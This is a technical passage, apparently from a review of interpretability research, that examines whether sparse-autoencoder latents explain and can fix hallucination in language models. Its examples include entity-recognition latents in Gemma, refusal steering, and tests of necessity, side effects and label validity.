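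The same shift may not occur in *MoRFI*. Palit and colleagues kept the new answers separate from the old ones, and when the new answers covered the whole vocabulary, their small model no longer collapsed and only forgot gradually. The unknown facts in *MoRFI* come from the same twelve relations as the known ones, so many answers must overlap. But facts that a model doesn't know probably have more obscure answers on average, so training on them could still push the model away from common country names and towards rare ones.

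If so, steering towards common names would partly undo the damage, and the objection about guessing would be much weaker. To test this, one can check whether the damaged model's wrong answers contain the training answers of the unknown facts more often than the known-only model's wrong answers do, and whether steering with the top latents removes those answers in particular.

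## Worked case: latents for known and unknown entities in chat models

The damaged *MoRFI* models failed to retrieve facts, and they answered every question because nobody had trained them to decline. A chat model can hallucinate for a different reason. Its developers usually train it to decline when it lacks the information, so it should decline a question about a basketball player it has no facts about. If it treats the unfamiliar name as familiar, it invents an answer instead.

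*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports latents in Gemma 2 2B that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. Steering with one of them made the chat version refuse almost every question in the paper's test. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reports that setting the same latent to values it takes on ordinary questions hardly changed the refusal rate.

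### Sorting entities and scoring latents

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with only one correct attribute, so a single lucky guess could not make an entity count as known.

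This procedure sorts entities, unlike SliCK, which sorts single facts. A film counts as known if the model can name its director and genre, even if it can't name its screenwriter.

They then ran SAEs from Gemma Scope on the residual stream at the last token of each name. For every latent in every layer, they compared how often it was active on the two groups:

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}.$$

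Here $f$ is the share of names on which the latent is active, and the score for known entities is the same difference with the terms swapped. A latent active on 70% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.65 for players. It could still score only 0.1 for songs, so they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens.

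The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best were latent 7957 at layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 at layer 15 for unknown ones. The unknown-entity latent activates on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men".

As a check, they used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

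| Share of songs with the latent active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference had the expected sign in all three models, but the unknown-entity latent was inactive on nearly half the songs in both Gemma models. A model that relied on this latent alone to decide when to decline would often answer when it shouldn't.

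Another possibility is that the latents only detect unusual strings of tokens. Ferrando and colleagues reject it because the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability of the current token was at most 0.067. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and such a rare event can't correlate strongly with anything measured on all tokens. If we treat the latent as on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens it is active on are almost one standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The correlation for the unknown-entity latent was about zero, which supports their conclusion better.

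### Steering the chat model towards refusal

Ferrando and colleagues tested steering on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown entities. They multiplied the latent's direction by between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector, and added it at the last token of the entity's name and at the markers that end the user's turn. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

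Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made it refuse almost 100% of them for all four entity types, and steering with the known-entity latent made it refuse slightly less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, except that the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals in Llama.

The latents are much better at producing refusals than at producing invented answers. The main example of an invented answer is a response to a question about Wilson Brown, which the model declines without steering and answers with it. The evidence that steering makes a model refuse questions about known entities is also uneven. For Gemma 2 2B, it is an example about a well-known basketball player, while for Llama the researchers measured the effect on 100 questions.

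For comparison, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents from the same layer at the same strength. Ten controls are more adequate here than in *MoRFI*, because the researchers chose their latents for separating known from unknown names before measuring refusals. They tuned the strength on separate validation questions. The controls do not test whether another latent that is often active on names would have worked as well.

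They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model altogether. For a direction $d$ of length 1, they changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream to

$$W' = W - W d\,d^{\top},$$

after which no layer can add anything along $d$. Refusals fell sharply. This is good evidence that the model needs something along that direction in order to refuse. It is less specific than ablating the latent, since it also removes whatever other latents and the reconstruction error contribute along $d$, at every layer and token.

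The response depends heavily on the steering strength. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300, it said it had no access to such information, and at 400 it said it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500, which is inside the range used for the main test, it began to describe him as a professional soccer player. At 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name, and at most higher strengths the text became garbled. One example is little evidence about the average effect, but it shows that stronger steering doesn't reliably produce a clearer refusal.

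### Why a base-model latent affects a chat model

The SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, and the researchers chose the latents based on what that model could recall. Since these latents also affect refusal in the chat model, Ferrando and colleagues conclude that pre-training had already produced a direction for unfamiliar names, and that chat fine-tuning repurposed it for declining to answer.

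This agrees with the evidence that SAEs often transfer to fine-tuned models, but steering alone shows only that later layers of the chat model respond to the direction when steering is strong. They might respond through a path that the model doesn't use on ordinary questions. The SAE may also lack directions that chat training created, so the experiment can't show how much of the refusal mechanism is new. If steering the base model with the same latent made it decline the same questions just as often, that would show that chat training didn't create the connection between the latent and refusal.

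### Attention heads that fetch attributes

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the latents affect recall. When Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about an entity, early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads copy the entity's attributes from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, a head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and one in layer 20 promotes "NBA".

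These heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even when the name was a known one, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. The researchers compared the average change in attention over later heads with the change under each of ten random latents, using 100 prompts. The table gives the number of random latents that the entity latent significantly outperformed:

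| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity latent failed, but the second-ranked one succeeded against nine of the ten. The strength was 100 for both Gemma models, about a fifth of that used to produce refusals in the 2B model.

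The attention result means that a single latent could contribute to both kinds of hallucination. If the latent fails to activate on an unfamiliar name, the model may answer when it should decline. The attention heads may retrieve too little information if the latent activates by mistake on a familiar name, and a model that has never learned to decline will then give a wrong answer.

The latents had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" in the expected direction, but the known-entity latent shifted it only slightly.

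### Latents that predict wrong answers

A chat model may recognise a name and still get the question wrong. To find signs of this, Ferrando and colleagues discarded refusals and compared correct with incorrect answers. They read the activations at a marker just before the answer, where the model may have gathered information about the whole question. They scored each latent by a t-statistic, the difference between its average activations for correct and incorrect answers divided by the uncertainty of that difference. They again ranked latents by their weakest score across entity types.

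In the chat version of Gemma 2B, from the previous generation, the best latent at layer 13 of 18 predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. This figure excludes basketball players because the model refused almost all questions about them. On general text, the latent is active where information is missing or undisclosed, for example when the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar separation.

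A latent with an AUC of 0.73 could help a developer flag risky answers, but it would miss many errors. The researchers tested the latent only as a predictor and did not steer with it.

### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers found a related arrangement of latents using attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed for single prompts and tested on an 18-layer model. In companion work, Anthropic applied the method to its chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the computation of the feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing one layer's vector. Each graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers check by changing latents in the original model.

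According to these graphs, the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" latents becomes active whenever a user addresses the assistant. Latents for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while latents for known entities and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball because the "can't answer" latents are suppressed. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppresses them, so the model apologises.

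The interventions mostly fit this account. Activating the known-answer latents for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them for Michael Jordan sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical".

The same work includes a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. Some known-entity latents were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" latents. When the researchers inhibited the known-entity latents strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The example also shows a limit of sorting entities into known and unknown, since Karpathy would probably count as known even though the model could not name one of his papers.

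Activating the unfamiliar-name latents was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Other interventions worked, but only at strengths well above the latents' normal activations, and Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism. Their evidence also comes from a few prompts, in a model whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The graphs don't show how the model computes its attention patterns, so they would miss the route through attention that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

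### The same latents at natural values

Both studies needed pushes far larger than the latents' normal activations, so it was unclear whether the models rely on these latents when nobody is steering. Che and Li tested this for latents 7957 and 11898 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They paired questions about unknown entities with matched questions about known ones and copied a latent's activation from one to the other. They call this installation, and it resembles the restoration test, except that the value comes from another question instead of another model. With $Y$ for the refusal rate, the strength of the effect is

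$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(\text{known, with the value from unknown}) - Y(\text{known})}{Y(\text{unknown}) - Y(\text{known})}.$$

Suppose the model refuses 70% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of questions about known ones. If installing the latent raises the refusal rate for known entities from 10% to 13%, then $\rho_{\text{install}} = 3/60 = 0.05$, so the latent on its own accounts for a twentieth of the difference. A value of 1 would mean that the latent accounts for the whole difference.

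Che and Li confirmed that the latents separate known from unknown names and that steering with the unknown-entity latent has a strong effect. But installation transferred only a small fraction of the difference in refusals, and refusals rose only when they pushed the unknown-entity latent beyond its natural range. An ineffective edit probably doesn't explain these weak results. The encoder registers only part of a push along this latent's direction, so they made the pushes about 3.5 times as long to reach the requested values. The test can also detect effects at natural values, since a direction fitted separately for ordinary refusals worked there.

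In another of their experiments, raising the known-entity latent to a natural value did not improve recall. The model answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias. Setting the latent in the alias question to its value for the common name did not restore the lost accuracy.

The results could be weak because the chosen latent was a poor one and the model's signal for unfamiliar names is spread over many latents. To test this, Che and Li also tried a difference-in-means direction between unknown and known entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, which would make sense if the model can also reach the same refusal in other ways. In Gemma, removing the direction had the stronger effect and installing it had a weak one, so the direction seems to contribute to refusal without being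 enough to cause it alone. Some signal for unfamiliarity seems to affect refusal in both models, but latent 11898 carries little of it.

Two other 2026 studies, which Che and Li summarise, also give evidence against a single switch. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects fabricated entities can differ from the one that steers refusal. Vicentino's replication in a Qwen model found that steering a single latent did not improve calibration (how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy). It also found that ablating several latents increased hallucination. This increase may mean that the latents jointly restrain unsupported answers, but ablating several at once can also damage a model's general performance.

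The preprint of *Do I Know This Entity?* has the wording "suggests that models might have self-knowledge", while the abstract published at ICLR 2025 has "shows that models can have self-knowledge". The preprint's more cautious wording fits the later evidence better.

### Medical questions

A small hackathon team tried a similar approach on medical questions with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and a commercial SAE for layer 19. In one experiment, the model judged whether a student's answer to a multiple-choice question was right. The team trained classifiers to predict when the model would hallucinate, using the latent activations for 1,623 questions, half of which the model knew. All the classifiers reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

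They then steered with latents that the classifiers had relied on. One, labelled as medical imaging techniques, lowered the hallucination rate by almost 6% from a baseline of 26%. They don't specify whether this means percentage points, which would put the rate at about 20%, or a share of the baseline, which would put it between 24% and 25%. At other strengths, the same latent raised the rate to as much as 75%. Another latent, labelled as advice against recommending medical interventions, only made the model worse. The reduction is the best result from a latent whose effect varied erratically with strength and which has no obvious link to the limits of the model's knowledge, so I would want to see it on new questions before relying on it.

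The team also used 1,170 known and 1,385 unknown diseases to look for entity latents. The latents most specific to unknown diseases had fitting labels, such as "The assistant needs clarification", but none was active almost exclusively on them. The team suggest that a larger model has partial knowledge of many diseases, so two questions per disease don't separate the groups cleanly. The SAE service also returned only the 100 most active latents for each question.

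### Summaries with invented details

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied hallucination in summarisation, where recall hardly matters. They had the chat version of Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content that the article didn't support. They hypothesise that unclear input activates concepts that aren't in it. In a small text model, for example, shuffling the words of a text raised the average number of active latents at layer 9 from 68 to 149.

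They predicted the scores from each latent's highest activation on the article, using a linear regression on four combinations of latents. At layer 11, the regression explained 27% of the variance in scores on new articles. They then set the ten most important of the 16,384 latents to zero, keeping the reconstruction error in place. Among the 252 summaries with the worst scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

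Part of this fall may be regression to the mean. If ablation only made the model write a different summary of each article, no better on average than the first, the worst quarter would still improve, because a second attempt rarely scores as badly as the worst first attempts. Suresh and colleagues compare scores before and after ablation, but do not compare them with scores after ablating ten random latents. That comparison would help test this explanation, as would the average change over all 1,006 summaries.

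The score also reflects faults other than invented facts. One of the printed improvements replaces a vague sentence about staying positive with an accurate account of a boy's illness, but the faults listed for the original summary are omissions and vagueness. A summary of a football article lost several false claims, including a wrong match date, but it also became much shorter, and a shorter summary has fewer chances for error.

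The regression also worked for trivia questions, where the model does have to recall facts. Its AUC for predicting errors was 0.71, close to the 0.73 for Ferrando and colleagues' uncertainty latent.

### Telling a wrong decision from a failed retrieval

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model should have declined or should have remembered. The following measurements can help distinguish the two:

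| Measurement | Wrong decision to answer | Failed retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompting before fine-tuning | The model never states the fact | The model states the fact |
| Many sampled answers now | Different guesses, or one stable wrong answer | The right answer may still appear |
| A successful intervention | The model declines | The model gives the right answer |

The last row is the most useful in practice, provided that experimenters count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 questions about known entities correctly and 20 wrongly. Of 100 questions about unknown entities, it declines 40 and answers 60 wrongly, so it hallucinates on 80 of the 200 questions, or 40%. If steering makes it decline all but 8 questions, of which it answers 5 correctly and 3 wrongly, the hallucination rate drops to 1.5%, but the model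 also loses 75 correct answers. Repairing retrieval would instead correct some of the 20 wrong answers about known entities without changing the refusals.

For this reason, a test of refusal needs answerable questions too. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, some of them about invented concepts, and reports both recall and precision. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of refused questions that are unanswerable. On this test, a model that refuses every question has perfect recall but 50% precision.

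Asking about invented names tests a model's decision to answer separately from its recall, because there are no facts to retrieve. *HalluLens* (2025) measures how often models accept such names as real. On one of its two tasks, Llama 3.1 405B accepted them in 11.5% of cases, and smaller Qwen 2.5 models did so relatively often. A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model knows the people it describes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models decline when a person's name is unfamiliar, while others always write a confident biography. Distinguishing the second group from models that know the person requires checking the stated facts.

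The two failures could still share a cause in the *MoRFI* models. Fine-tuning on unknown facts might have made the models represent familiar names as unfamiliar, which would reduce attention to those names and impair recall. This would be easy to check, because Ferrando and colleagues found their entity latents for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in the same SAE suites that *MoRFI* used. One could record those latents' activations, and the attention to each name, on questions that the known-only model gets right and the unknown-only model gets wrong. If the unknown-entity latent is more active in the unknown-only model, resetting it to its value in the known-only model would test whether the change contributes to the errors.

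## What a successful intervention leaves unproven

Suppose steering a hallucinating model along a latent's direction restores several hundred correct answers, the gain holds on new questions, and matched controls have no effect. This establishes that the edit makes this model more accurate on questions like these. It doesn't establish the broader claims people usually want to make, for example that the latent represents what its label names, that the model needs the latent, or that the edit undid the damage from fine-tuning.

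### Labels and effects

The changes of voice in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* show that a label can fail to predict the effect of steering. In Qwen3 1.7B, the latent was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so its label was "AI self-disclaimer". If the label also described the latent's effect, pushing it up should produce more disclaimers and pushing it down should produce fewer. The researchers asked the model eight questions about its identity and sampled twelve answers to each at five steering coefficients:

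| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model's contemplative voice replaced many of them, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, versus 89 without steering. The result was cleaner for Gemma 2 2B, where a coefficient of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. About 89% of the text was free of heavy repetition. It is unclear how common such switches are. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no other coherent switch, but Qwen's text had already broken down at the strengths where its style changed.

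Labels can also be wrong about what activates a latent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied latents that seemed to detect reasoning in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (titled *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* in the ICML 2026 version). For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activation had the largest standardised difference between step-by-step solutions and ordinary text. Then they inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into text without reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination, though some of the increases were small. In the main results, 23–66% of the latents showed a large increase (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

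They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining latents. It wrote texts without reasoning meant to activate each latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 latents met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, since absorption alone can make a latent miss some cases it should cover. The result is good evidence that "reasoning" is the wrong label for these latents, but they could still play a part in reasoning.

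Ma and colleagues also give a reason why SAEs would favour surface cues. Suppose reasoning text adds a component of length 1 along a single direction for the word "wait", and another of length 1 for the reasoning itself, spread evenly over 100 directions with 0.1 in each. If all the directions are at right angles and the sparsity weight $\lambda$ is 0.3, the best sparse code subtracts 0.15 from each activation and sets any negative result to zero. The "wait" latent then has an activation of 0.85, and the other 100 latents have zero. An SAE could similarly miss a habit of answering without support if that habit is spread over many directions, while still having an active latent for some word in the prompt format.

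The study's steering test is less informative than the rest of its results. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but steering with two of the three latents cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6% with one and 20.2% with the other. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Steering probably stopped the model from answering in the expected form, which makes it hard to draw any conclusion about its reasoning.

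A hallucination study can test a latent's label by using it to make predictions. If a latent is labeled "locations", steering with it should correct a larger share of errors about where places are than of errors about people's occupations. The latent should also be active when a place name appears in text that asks no question, and stay active when the experimenter rewords a question to avoid "located". If its activity depends on the word "located" instead, the label is wrong, even if steering improves accuracy.

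### Whether the model needs the latent

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents tied to a single word and its variants. Ablating such a latent has an unusually clear expected effect, since it should make the model less likely to produce that word. They ablated these latents at every layer the SAEs covered, in seven combinations of model and SAE, and measured how much the word's logit fell. In 178 of 208 layers, it fell significantly more than when they ablated latents of similar activation.

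"Necessary" has a weak meaning here. Ablating a latent for a proper noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.07 on average. If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the noun's odds by $e^{-0.07} \approx 0.93$, which would rarely change an answer. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which would multiply the odds by about 0.59 under the same assumption.

The result also depends on the layer and the SAE. In Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope SAEs but in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs.

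The latents from Llama Scope, the suite that *MoRFI* used for Llama, seem especially easy to replace. Cho and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream vector right after ablation and checked the word's rank among all tokens. The word stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of the Llama Scope latents, compared with 62–71% for the SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. They call this recovery, but they measured it at the same layer as the ablation, so it suggests that other parts of the vector already carried the word and isn't evidence that later layers repaired it. They attribute the difference between Llama Scope and the Gemma 2 SAEs to how the SAEs were trained, but their causal results for Llama Scope come only from Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, so the models may explain part of it.

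Ablating several latents together can reveal that a model needs them as a group, even when redundancy hides this in single ablations. Hoang and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B match words in a prompt to labels defined earlier in it. Nine latents of one SAE were active on nearly all such prompts. Ablating all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other latents with similar activation reduced it to 93.6% on average. As they point out, this doesn't establish that the model needs each of the nine.

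*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives a clear example of a set of latents mattering more than its members. Suppressing any one of three latents in Qwen left unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, intact. Suppressing all three at the same coefficient put meaningless codes in place of content in 7 of 72 answers. Suppressing five other sets of three produced no such codes in 360 answers, though it damaged the text in other ways.

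A hallucination study should therefore ablate its candidate latents both individually and together, and count the answers that change from wrong to right. If ablating ten latents together corrects 200 answers but no single ablation corrects more than 10, the experimenter can restore the latents one at a time to see which ones bring the errors back. Repeating the test with a second SAE for the same model would show whether the need to ablate several latents together comes from the model or from one particular SAE.

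### Effects that change with the question

An intervention adds or removes the same direction every time, but the effect on the output passes through all the later layers and can differ between questions. Hoang and colleagues measured how much. They ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded the change in all the logits as a vector $\Delta_i$ for each context $i$, and computed the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

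$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k).$$

A value near 1 means that the latent has the same effect in every context. The measure was applied to latents that a search had selected for controlling which country Gemma 2 2B assigns to a city. Across three SAEs, 10,632 of these latents had measurable effects in at least eight contexts, but only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% had some simpler structure, such as effects confined to a few directions. Among 239 latents selected for copying, rule-following and similar tasks, three had a consistent direction. The exact counts depend on the chosen cut-offs, and all the results come from one layer of one model, but consistent effects were rare in every SAE tested.

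Inconsistent effects are a drawback when steering towards a topic, but they may be desirable when restoring facts. Suppose a latent helps the model retrieve countries, so that steering with it raises "Italy" for Milan, "France" for Lyon and "Germany" for Munich. The changes in these three logits are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so $C = 0$ even though steering helps with every question. A direction that always raises "Italy" produces the change $(1,0,0)$ each time, so it has $C = 1$ but helps only with Milan.

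So $C$ could help separate restored recall from a preference for common names, which accuracy and the recovery measure in *MoRFI* can't do. The experimenter would compute $C$ for the steered model and measure how much the right answer's lead over its closest competitor changes on each question. The results would point to recall if $C$ is low and the lead grows for many different answers, or to guessing if $C$ is high and the lead grows only for a few common countries. A low $C$ alone is not evidence of recall, because a direction that disrupts each question differently would also produce one.

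### Side effects elsewhere in the model

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured the side effects in two ways. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the effect in each context and the latent's mean effect. Collateral spread is the number of latents at a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

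The study predicted both from statistics available before any steering, including how close a latent's decoder direction is to others in the dictionary and how strongly the direction affects the logits directly. The predictions ranked latents better than a baseline that used only how often each latent is active. The average gain in rank correlation was 0.19 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B.

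Duan then picked latents by their predicted side effects and steered with them on new text. In Llama, the 25 latents predicted to do best had a collateral spread of 0.209, about a quarter lower than the 0.281 for the 25 predicted to do worst. The two groups had almost the same stability, at 0.220 and 0.212. In GPT-2 Small, both measures improved. In Gemma, the spread fell only from 0.450 to 0.433 and stability didn't improve. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a prediction rule fitted to one model may not work for another. Within one model, such a rule could help decide which of several hundred candidates to steer with first.

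Collateral spread can occur without harm. If steering restores the retrieval of a fact, many later latents have to change because the model is now processing a different answer. The measurements also used a fixed coefficient of 1 at the last token, whereas hallucination studies often steer much more strongly. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage in collateral spread faded when Duan doubled the coefficient.

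Standard checks can miss the damage that strong steering does to a model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports conditions in which a detector for loops and very short outputs found no failures, although the text had only about a third of the usual lexical diversity. The model was recycling phrases without repeating any single word often enough to trigger the detector. A hallucination study that tests longer answers should therefore also compare their lexical diversity with that of the unsteered model's answers.

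It helps to compare directions at strengths that restore the same number of answers, say 300. The experimenter then measures the loss on ordinary text and unrelated questions at those strengths. Without this matching, a weak direction can look harmless only because it does very little.

### Later layers and unnatural activations

The effect of an ablation combines the loss of the latent's direct contribution with the resulting changes in later layers. Suppose a latent directly adds 2 to the lead of "Greece" over "Italy" as the answer for Milan's country. After the ablation, a later attention head that normally adds nothing to this lead adds 1.5, so the lead drops by only 0.5. An experimenter who takes that drop as the latent's direct contribution underestimates it by a factor of four.

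Normalisation can have a similar effect without a backup component. LayerNorm scales the rest of the vector up after an ablation, just as it scales it down after a long push. If the latent's contribution has length 6 and is at right angles to the rest, which has length 8, removing it makes the rest about 25% stronger. This could restore the original answer or produce a new error.

The depth results of Cho and colleagues are compatible with later layers compensating for an ablation. In the Gemma models, ablating a latent in an early layer caused 4–16 times as much total disruption in the layers after it as ablating one in a late layer, but had a smaller effect on the word's final logit. The comparison is rough because an early layer has more layers after it where disruption can add up. A more direct test would hold the outputs of all later layers at their original values during the ablation,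 leaving only its direct effect. Releasing those layers one at a time would then show where the response arises.

Steering can succeed through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary questions. The following example simplifies a construction from a proof by Guo and colleagues. Suppose ordinary questions only produce activation vectors of the form $(x, 0)$. Model A outputs $x$, and model B outputs $x + 5y$, where $y$ is the second entry. The two models behave identically on every ordinary question. Adding $(0, 1)$ to the activation raises model B's output by 5 and leaves model A's unchanged. Steering has revealed a real property of model B, but that property never affects its output on ordinary questions.

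Strong steering takes a language model's activations far from their usual values. In one Qwen condition in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, the steered activations were 1.57 times as long as the originals and had a cosine similarity of only 0.64 with them. Steering in random directions at the same strength reduced lexical diversity by about a third, so almost any steering this strong does some damage. In *MoRFI*, the most effective steering vectors were also longer than the entire average shift between the two models.

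A hallucination study should report how much of the gain remains when steering keeps the latent within the range it reaches on similar questions without steering. Che and Li found that refusals rose only when they pushed Gemma's unknown-entity latent beyond that range. If all the gain lies outside the range, the experimenter has found a way to control the model but has not explained its errors.

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that a suppressed behaviour can return through other directions even while the chosen latents stay clamped.

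### Comparison with simpler directions

A successful intervention also doesn't show that the SAE found a better direction than simpler methods would have. The best-known evidence against that claim comes from AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. They concluded that simple baselines do better than SAEs and that prompting works best. In the benchmark, a model follows an instruction while being steered towards a concept such as baseball. A language model then scores the text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$, and a zero on any of the three makes the final score zero.

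Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) reply that the problem was partly the choice of latents. AxBench relied on labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept a latent only if its activity matched a tag well and its output score, a measure from Arad and colleagues, passed a threshold. With these latents, steering came close to LoRA on AxBench but still did worse than prompting.

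This supports the view that the selection of latents matters, but other differences could have contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all of them. They also kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so they tested concepts for which the SAE had a suitable latent. A user who wants to steer towards one particular concept may find that the SAE has no suitable latent for it.

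Other comparisons are also unfavourable to SAEs. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers built on latents have no practical advantage. According to Hoang and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with parts frozen at their random starting values did about as well as fully trained ones at editing and classification. If that holds for factual recall, a successful intervention on a latent would be little evidence that SAE training found a unit the model uses.

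None of these benchmarks measures the recovery of lost facts, so a hallucination study needs its own comparison. The difference-in-means vector and a linear probe trained to separate the two models' activations are natural baselines, but they can point in different directions. Suppose the first entry of each activation vector contains a signal plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The probe does best by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. The two models' average activations differ only along $(1, 0)$, which is the difference-in-means direction. Steering with the probe's direction would also change the second entry, which contains no signal.

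Two further baselines would make the comparison more demanding. One is a vector trained directly to raise the probability of the right answers, which estimates how much any single direction could recover. The other is a prompt with a few solved examples. If the prompt restores as many answers as the latent does, steering has no practical advantage. All the methods need equally thorough tuning on the same development questions.

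### Claims from weakest to strongest

The table lists the claims a study can make about a latent and hallucinated answers, starting with the weakest.

| Claim | Evidence required | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the errors | Its activation differs with the errors, on new questions and in retrained models | Whether changing it affects any answer |
| Able to change answers | Steering restores more answers on new questions than equally well-tuned controls do | Whether the model uses the direction when nobody steers |
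| Needed for the errors | Ablating it, or restoring its healthy value, removes errors | Whether it can cause them without other changes |
| Sufficient for the errors | Giving it the damaged model's value makes a healthy model produce the same wrong answers | What changed the latent, and how it acts on later layers |
| The mechanism of the errors | Tests of every step from the training data to the wrong answer | Whether other mechanisms cause similar errors |

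The size of the association between a latent's activation and the output is a poor guide to how much intervening on the latent will change the output. When Guo and colleagues selected latents by how steeply the output rose with their activation across prompts, this slope was typically more than a hundred times the model's response to a small intervention on the latent.

The order reflects how much each claim explains, but a stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. A direction can change answers without being associated with the errors, and a latent can be sufficient without being necessary, so a study of the mechanism has to test each claim separately.

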